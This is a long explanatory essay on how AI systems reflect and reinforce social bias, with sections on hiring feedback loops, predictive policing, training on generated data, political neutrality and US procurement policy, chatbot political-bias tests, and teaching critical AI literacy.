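An employer can't assume that any of these results apply to its own software, which may combine a model with other programs, instructions and cut-offs. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. To find out, an auditor would have to test Workday's own product on the kinds of jobs and applicants it handles, and check whether the people it rejects would have done the work well.

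## How AI systems reinforce the biases they reflect

An audit of Workday's software could show how it treats applicants today, but not whether recruiters who use it become more biased or whether its rejections distort the training data for the next version. An AI system could reinforce a bias because people pick it up from the system, because the system's decisions determine the data it is later trained on, or because its output becomes part of what people see and what other models are trained on.

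### Recruiters with a biased adviser

Many employers have a person check the software's recommendations. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (Wilson, speaking to the University of Washington). This review protects applicants only if the person notices a bias and corrects it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do.

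The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for 16 occupations. Half were high-status, well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, badly paid jobs, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him, so every remaining selection had two men from one group and one from the other.

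Participants made their first choice without advice and the next three with simulated AI recommendations. Neutral recommendations included one man from each group, and severely biased ones included only candidates from one group. Moderately biased recommendations favoured a group about as often as three real embedding models had favoured white candidates. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white men.

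| Advice | High status: advice | High status: people | Low status: advice | Low status: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

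Participants showed no clear preference for either group when they received no advice or neutral advice. They closely matched moderately biased advice, and followed severely biased advice about 85 to 90% of the time. They did so whichever group the advice favoured, which suggests they were deferring to it rather than using it to excuse a prejudice they already had.

Even participants who called the advice unimportant often followed it. When severely biased advice matched common stereotypes, favouring white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. When it contradicted those stereotypes, their choices moved by 49.3 points. People may resist a bias they recognise, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

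The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow such advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the software choose between them. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody would hold them responsible for a bad choice. But real recruiters also choose between similar candidates in a hurry, and a reviewer is least likely to catch a bias when there is no obvious mistake.

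Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The order of the tasks had an effect that depended on the status of the job, but no comparison between particular conditions was statistically significant. Among those who took the test first, the preference for black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs tended to rise by about 13%. The university's summary says that bias dropped 13% in this group, which overstates the evidence. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the effect is real, any reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

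### Learning a machine's bias

Wilson and colleagues' participants could see the advice while they chose. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied whether an AI system's bias also affects judgments that people make before they see its answer.

Researchers showed fifty people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Another fifty people, who had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of the network's answers, then judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial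 answers were "more sad" for 56.3% of the 300 sets and 61.4% of the last fifty.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If the answers have nothing to do with the faces, the network makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common one. Recruiters' decisions are inconsistent too, so a slight preference in a firm's records could become a strong one in its résumé sorter.

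People did not amplify the bias in the same way. A group that studied other people's answers instead of the network's later answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and their answers had no clear effect on the next group. Participants' beliefs about their partner also mattered. When a partner disagreed, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if the partner was an AI system but 11% if it was a person. Those who had the network as a partner but believed it was a person were answering "more sad" only 55.3% of the time by the end.

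The influence can also be good. In a task with moving dots, an accurate program made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

Seeing sadness in faces is not a social bias, and the researchers measured the change immediately. They did not train a second network on the altered judgments, so they observed only one cycle of the feedback loop. Like the résumé experiment, this is laboratory evidence. To find out whether recruiters adopt a tool's bias at work, researchers could compare the recruiters' unaided choices before and after a year of using the tool.

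### Two police districts

A system can also reinforce a bias without changing anyone's mind, if its decisions determine which facts people record. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have 12 past records from district A and 10 from district B. Every day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds and records one offence there. Because A starts with more records, the patrol always goes to A, and B never gets a new record. After 100 days A has 112 records and B still has 10. Every record is true, but A now appears to have about eleven times as much crime as B.

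The software could instead choose the district at random, in proportion to the records. A's chance of getting the first patrol is then 12/22. After that patrol, the average share of records that come from A is

(12 + 12/22) / 23 = 12/22

which is the same as before. This holds on every later day too, so after 100 days A has on average about 66.5 records and B about 55.5. The initial skew no longer grows on average, but nothing corrects it, even after 100 patrols of two districts with equal crime. Single runs vary widely, and in about a third of them B ends up ahead in the long run.

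In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the proportional rule as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Each random draw sends a patrol to the district of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run mix of colours depends only on the starting numbers and chance. If one has more crime, even slightly, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. For example, if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the share of patrols that go to the second district approaches 100%.

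Reports from residents weaken this effect because they don't depend on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues compared two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, and estimated that 56.7% of the combined drug crime happened in the first. When their model used only offences that patrols discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula sends about 60% of patrols there, which is much closer to its estimated share of the crime. This assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report the same proportion of crimes.

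The researchers also propose a correction, which is to discard more of the discoveries from places that get more patrols. In the two-district example, the software would keep a discovery from A with probability 10/22 and one from B with probability 12/22. Each district's chance of gaining a record on the first day is then

12/22 × 10/22

so both gain records at the same rate and their shares move towards 50%. The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. Under the rule that always sends the patrol to A, there are no discoveries from B to keep.

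Hiring systems have the same problem, as Ensign and colleagues point out, because a firm learns how well people work only if it hires them. The former conscripts who scored 0.23 would fall below almost any cut-off, so the firm would never hire one and never learn that four in five of them do well. To find out, it would have to hire some low-scoring applicants.

### Does this happen in real policing?

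The best-known study of such a loop is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). It applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to American police, to Oakland's records of drug crime. Lum and Isaac compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national health survey. Two poor and largely non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have sent police to black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents'. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these offences to the data. The algorithm predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

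Oakland's police records were uneven, but the study simulated the loop. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for the police. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports that PredPol also objected that it does not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offered an independent measure of the crime, and she argued that the same problem arises with any crime that police record more fully in some places than in others.

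How far predictive policing software reinforces bias depends on how the crime records it uses are produced. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) point out in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most such software uses crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. A patrol does not produce a burglary report just by being nearby. They analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day was randomly assigned a patrol map drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which they had received. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

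This is field evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but it does not show that either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests could have been biased. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, add that the trial did not examine where police would be concentrated after the algorithm had been used for a long time, which is when a feedback loop would appear.

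Victims' reports can be skewed too. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others. Districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate. Here the bias deprives people of police protection instead of exposing them to too many patrols.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with the simpler practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. When the researchers used all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and one of the simpler methods sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop strengthens whatever skew the records start with, so the direction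 of the bias can differ from city to city.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a Markup investigation that found PredPol's real predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. To establish a feedback loop, however, investigators would have to show that the predictions changed later records and that those records changed later predictions. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, is a clearer real case. It consistently overestimated the spread from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had started to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

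### Models that learn from other models

Much of the text that developers now collect for training comes partly from earlier models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of the pages web crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, so a developer who favors well-connected sites collects less AI text.

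Whether a bias grows from one model to the next depends on how the models write, much as the skew in the police records depended on the rule for sending patrols. Suppose a model gives a nurse a 90% chance of being a woman. If 90% of the nurses in its text are women, a model that learns from this text will on average also arrive at 90%. But developers often set models to choose likely words even more often than their probabilities imply. Suppose this setting raises the odds to the power of 1.25. The odds of 9 to 1 then become

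9^1.25 ≈ 15.6 to 1

so 94% of the nurses in the text are women. If the next model learns this figure and writes with the same setting, the share rises to 97%, and one model later to 99%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general process, in which generated text over-represents majority views, leaves out rarer ones, and does so more with every round.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on a very small model with half a billion weights. They first trained it on 27,752 short human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they gave it the opening words of each biography, let it write the rest, and trained it on the results. After each round, they tested how well it recognised people's professions from other human-written biographies. Their measure of the gap between men and women,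 where 0 means no gap, rose from 13.2 to 19.4. For example, the model was already better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, and both differences grew.

In a second version, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The model also recognised fewer professions correctly. The gap may therefore have narrowed only because the model had become worse for everyone.

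Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities noticeably decline. In the first round of the main version, the gap grew while the knowledge score hardly changed, which fits this conclusion, but in later rounds both got worse. Bias did not grow on every measure. On the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly less often after five rounds than before. The researchers replaced all the biographies with generated ones, while developers usually mix generated text with human writing. Other studies have found that mixing can prevent or reduce the general decline.

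In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced photographs in two standard training collections with generated images and trained new models on the mixtures. Bias increased on some tasks and decreased on others, perhaps because of flaws in the images such as blurred faces. *Position* (2026), a paper about how models change during training, treats it as an open question whether generated data compounds bias or only makes it harder to detect. Generated text has reached the web, but the evidence that it increases social bias in later models comes from small experiments with mixed results.

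### Pictures that change expectations

Generated material can also influence people who never ask an AI system for advice. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of them, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Before seeing the generated pictures, they chose the white man 32.4% of the time. After seeing a series of these pictures, shown three at a time for 1.5 seconds, they chose him 38.2% of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

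Participants chose again right after seeing the pictures, so the effect might have faded by the next day. But people see such pictures repeatedly in advertisements and on social media, and a child might hear hundreds of generated stories with hardly any female animals. Such long exposure could have larger effects, but they are much harder to measure because people also get their expectations from many other sources.

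### One system or many judges

A single biased system can do more harm than many biased people because it makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten firms, and each firm's recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject the same person is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. If all ten firms use one sorter that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, it gives each person the same answer ten times, so 30% of them get no interview anywhere. The average applicant receives three rejections in both cases, but with the shared sorter some people receive all of them.

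A shared sorter also makes a difference between groups more serious. Suppose the rate of wrongful rejection is 30% for group A and 40% for group B. With independent recruiters, only about one in 10,000 members of group B fails to get a single interview. With the shared sorter, 40% of group B and 30% of group A get no interviews. The contrast is smaller in practice, because many recruiters share the same prejudices and so are not fully independent. But some recruiters are less prejudiced than others, and someone unfairly rejected by one can try another firm.

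Uniform answers may also make a bias easier to learn. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned the network's bias quickly partly because its answers were less erratic than a person's. Someone who consults the same software every day sees the same leaning each time, whereas the different leanings of ten colleagues would partly cancel out.

Sharing a hiring algorithm can also hurt employers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that firms using the same algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a separate, less accurate method. If the shared algorithm underrates a good applicant, every firm does, whereas separate methods give that applicant another chance.

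It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a company whose models assess job applicants. It found 42 models shared by different employers, but very few people had applied to two employers with the same model, so people in these data were rarely rejected everywhere by the same model. Separate products could still behave alike if their makers build them on the same language model.

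Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* models a job market in which a shared algorithm leaves firms worse off but applicants better off on average. A fault in shared software also needs correcting only once, as with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. But someone has to find the fault first, and an applicant rejected ten times cannot tell whether the decisions came from ten recruiters or one program.

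## Whether an AI system can be made politically neutral

When an image generator shows financial managers mostly as white men, a critic on the left sees a bias that the developer should correct. A critic on the right may see the correction itself as bias, because a developer who decides how many women to show could be imposing a political view. Both agree that AI isn't neutral, but they disagree about what a neutral system would do.

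Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about governments. In 1993, John Rawls distinguished several meanings of neutrality. Neutrality of intention means not trying to favour any view. Neutrality of procedure means treating every view by the same rules. Neutrality of effect means that no view gains or loses followers as a result. Rawls thought no government could achieve neutrality of effect, since any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others. Joseph Raz had argued in 1986 that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

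A chatbot can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose 60 of its 100 users support the death penalty and 40 oppose it. The chatbot gives everyone the best arguments on both sides, at equal length, and one in ten users in each camp changes their mind. Six people leave the larger camp and four join it, so support falls to 58. The developer did not intend to help either side and applied the same rule to both, but opponents of the death penalty gained.

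### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every answer to a political question takes a position, because there is no neutral point between left and right.
2. Refusing to answer also takes a side, because it helps whichever side is already stronger.
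3. Training gives a system political leanings, through the data and the people who rate its answers.
4. So no AI system can be completely neutral.

The first premise, that a moderate view is still a political position, is correct. Someone who wants the death penalty only for terrorists disagrees with people on both sides. But a chatbot can describe the arguments for and against the death penalty without endorsing any of them. It still has to choose which arguments to include and how to word them. Fisher and colleagues add that the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. They concede that people who accept those values may be able to achieve a narrower neutrality, in which the justification for a rule doesn't assume that one way of life is best.

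The second premise is about effects. In the invented example, silence would have left the majority at 60, so it would have helped the stronger side compared with a balanced answer. But a developer whose chatbot declines death penalty questions from every user, whatever their beliefs, still follows a neutral procedure. Effects also differ in size, so the premise doesn't show that silence is as partisan as campaigning.

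Good evidence supports the third premise, since post-training can even magnify the opinions in its examples. But developers can also use post-training to move a model's opinions the other way, so the premise shows that neutrality takes work, not that it is impossible. Fisher and colleagues say only that neutrality is "currently" out of technical reach. They also point out that a model's answers vary by chance. If a chatbot argued for abolition in half its replies and against it in the other half, it would be balanced on average, but every user would read a one-sided reply.

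The argument is therefore strongest against neutral effects. Neutral intentions may be possible, but as Fisher and colleagues note, nobody can be sure what a decision-maker intended. A neutral procedure is easier to check because outsiders can test whether a system treats two views alike.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues adopt Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight techniques that bring an AI system closer to neutrality without making it fully neutral. The table applies these techniques to the question "Should the state abolish the death penalty?"

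| Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | No help, even for a student who needs the arguments for an essay |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as which states have the death penalty | The question stays open, and the choice of fact may hint at a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Long answers, and weak arguments may look as good as strong ones |
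| Output transparency | A one-sided answer, labelled as such | The answer can still persuade people |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | No account of the user's own situation |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's politics | Less contact with opposing views |
| System transparency | An answer from a model whose known leanings the developer has published | The leanings remain, and can sway even users who know about them |
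| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

Some of these techniques exclude each other. Uniform neutrality requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, *x* is the question, and K and L are what the system knows about two different users. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ whenever the users' politics do. Uniform neutrality also has a gap, which Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, because a chatbot that told every user to support abolition would satisfy the formula.

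Reasonable pluralism, a term from Rawls, comes closest to what most people probably mean by a neutral answer. It is difficult to apply because Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. A chatbot that listed every view on the death penalty would have to include the view that shoplifters should be executed, and if it leaves that view out, someone has judged it unreasonable.

Fisher and colleagues had to decide which questions call for several viewpoints when they tested four models. They wanted several viewpoints on 150 political questions, each phrased in 20 ways. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of those, which they counted as too cautious.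 Deciding that a chatbot need not argue both sides of slavery is a moral judgment, though most people would probably agree with it. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checks of a sample found only 75% agreement.

### The American government's attempt

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that tries to write political neutrality into federal contracts for language models. His stated reason was that Americans will increasingly rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model makes its output less accurate. He called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies. His examples included a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures, and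 another that would not make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

These examples give the government a reasonable case. A picture of a black Founding Father is historically wrong whatever one's politics, and the order attributes the error to training that put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. Like any buyer, the government also has reason to want software that gets facts right.

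Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet that last condition by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. This part of the policy combines neutral intentions with what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. It doesn't clearly forbid unintended leanings that a model picked up from its training text.

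On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to apply the order. It deals mostly with documentation. Agencies must ask every seller for rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also request the system prompt, the content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, but should avoid asking for the model's weights. Compliance is a condition of payment, and an agency can cancel the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too, and it expires after two years unless OMB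 extends it.

Hickok (2026) argues that the memo lets sellers evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. OMB also doesn't define how balanced an answer has to be. The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 leaves room for interpretation too. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance describes compliance as mandatory and supplies three templates: a form for choosing which documents to require, wording for requests to sellers, and wording for contracts. Military buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

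### Vague terms, and a named opponent

Software companies have objected most to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in July that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures. The draft clause told contractors to reduce bias, but its neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering a model's output. The government could also judge models by its own tests, which it need not disclose, and make a company pay to remove a model that failed. The alliance asked that the clause use widely accepted public tests and require only "commercially reasonable efforts". Palantir and Nvidia also had major objections to the draft, including to its neutrality principles, as Will (2026) reports in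 *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The complaint about vagueness is sound, though companies have an obvious interest in weaker duties. If a developer adjusts a picture generator until the share of men among the financial managers it depicts matches the share among American financial managers, the pictures become more accurate, which fits the truth-seeking principle. But the order's description of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which might cover the same adjustment. The developer can't tell from the text which reading an agency would adopt.

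Civil liberties groups object instead that the policy itself takes a side. In April 2026, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argued that an earlier draft of the clause contradicted itself by requiring unbiased AI while listing particular viewpoints as unwelcome. The order's description of DEI also includes using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which some researchers use to explain differences between groups. In August, EPIC (2026) and three partner groups warned that undefined principles and government-run tests would let an administration put political pressure on developers.

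A defender of the order could reply that "such as" introduces an example and the rule covers left-wing and right-wing dogmas alike. OMB's version supports this reading, because it repeats the principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Officials could apply that version even-handedly. But the order itself names only an ideology that its authors oppose, and a company that wants to keep its contracts will probably worry more about seeming left-wing than right-wing. The policy would be easier to defend as neutral if it included examples from both sides and the tests were public.

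GSA's final contract language took effect on 19 October 2026 with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

### The Washington Post's test

An agency that wanted to enforce neutrality would have to measure it. In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to six models, as Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter noted whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

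| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles, and Elon Musk promotes Grok as "anti-woke". Both models still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers, which suggests that a developer's intentions do not fully determine a model's politics. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products.

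*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checked how much of the result came from the method. Its author repeated the test with two of the models and removed the restrictions one after another. The table again shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
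| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words leave a model little room to present a second side. The Post's system prompt also told models to write for ninth-graders and not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, though the effect was within the margin of error.

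The last row differs from the others because it changes the questions instead of the instructions. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. A model that said no counted as left-leaning, although many conservatives would say no too. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is sensible, but choosing it meant deciding which disputes should be treated as having two sides, and a threshold of 10% or 50% could have given a different result.

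The wording of the questions also mattered. Another question asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Few people of any party want to argue against academic freedom. The conservative answer would be easier to defend if the question asked whether elected officials or professors should decide what a public university teaches.

Mentioning both sides doesn't make an answer neutral, since a model could describe both and always recommend the same one. Two newer AI models therefore rescored the answers from the final condition, and the author checked samples by hand. The graders found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. They judged 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to be left of centre overall, but only 10.5% to be solidly left. They judged 81.1% of Claude's to be even-handed and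 15.8% centre-left. So the Post's method greatly exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but correctly identified their direction.

Part of that leaning may come from evidence rather than ideology. One example in the essay is tariffs, which many Republicans also considered harmful before Trump. The essay also cites a 2024 finding that reward models trained only to prefer true statements still leaned modestly left. If that holds for current models, a company could follow the order's truth-seeking principle and still fail a test of its neutrality principle.

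### Quizzes and paired prompts

Other researchers give chatbots online political quizzes, in which the chatbots must agree or disagree with short statements. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used such quizzes but calls them imperfect because they oversimplify people's beliefs and can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

A forced choice can also make a slight leaning look extreme. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45% on each of 20 statements, and agreeing is always the left-wing answer. If the researchers record only the more likely answer, the model gets a left-wing score of 20 out of 20. The same model might describe both sides every time if it were asked open-ended questions. A score in the middle can mislead too, because a model that gives ten far-left answers and ten far-right ones can get the same total as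 one that is moderate on everything.

Developers have mostly tested models for even-handedness rather than neutrality. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes a test that checks whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of the death penalty and another against it, and an AI grader then compares the two. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the even-handedness scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

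This test measures procedure, so a model can pass it and still have a political leaning. It could write two equally good essays on request and then recommend abolition to everyone who asks what the state should do. That helps explain how GPT-5 could score 89% on this test while its successor, GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers in the Post's test. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in Anthropic's test, but did so in only 46% of its answers.

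Measured bias also depends on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with a GPT model as graders. Claude marked some pairs of answers as uneven because one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive than the other, and it seemed to give such differences more weight than the GPT model did. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Companies that design and run tests of the models they sell have a reason to choose a flattering method, although Anthropic has published enough detail for others to check its test.

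Researchers can also ask the public whether a model's answers are slanted. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, 10,000 Americans judged answers from older models. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, and that more users trusted models instructed to be neutral. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. Fisher and colleagues cite other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, so it isn't clear which kind of chatbot would attract more users.

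Agreement between Republicans and Democrats is a practical standard for an American agency, but it only shows where the centre of American politics is. A chatbot that treats universal public health insurance as an open question may seem balanced in Texas but oddly right-wing in Britain, where most conservatives accept it.

By the Post's measure, Gemini was by far the most neutral of the six models. It was also the only one to offer an argument for conquering other countries' territory.

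## What students need to understand about AI bias

Companies, officials and researchers disagree about what a neutral AI system would be. Few students have learned more about AI than how to write good prompts, which isn't enough to follow that dispute easily. According to UC Davis' *New Study Calls for a More Critical Approach to AI Education*, schools are teaching students to use AI tools but not to question them. *We're changing the system with this one* (Tanksley, 2024) describes a course for 40 Black high-school students in California. All of them had encountered AI at school, in safety software, content filters or ChatGPT, but no school had explicitly taught them about it.

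### Using AI, explaining it and questioning it

Critical AI literacy is the ability to question whose choices and interests an AI system reflects. It differs from the skill of getting good results from an AI tool and from technical knowledge of how the tool works.

Suppose a class of fourteen-year-olds uses a chatbot to write animal stories for younger pupils, and nearly all the bears are male. A student who is skilled at using the chatbot asks for a female bear and gets one. A student with technical knowledge can explain that the model picks likely words, and that its training made it more likely to call a bear "he" than "she". A student with critical AI literacy asks who decided what a good story is, whether it matters that small children hear so little about female animals, and who could change that.

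A student who is skilled at using the chatbot can fix the bias in one story, but everyone else's stories will stay the same. Technical knowledge can help students explain how the pattern arose, but not judge whether it is unfair. For example, an engineer could describe how the hospital software predicted costs without asking why it was designed to predict them.

To find out whether a suspicion of bias is right, students have to collect examples and count them. If a chatbot made half the bears in its stories female, three male bears in a row would still turn up one time in eight, so a student who complains after three stories may be reacting to chance. Ten in a row would turn up about one time in a thousand.

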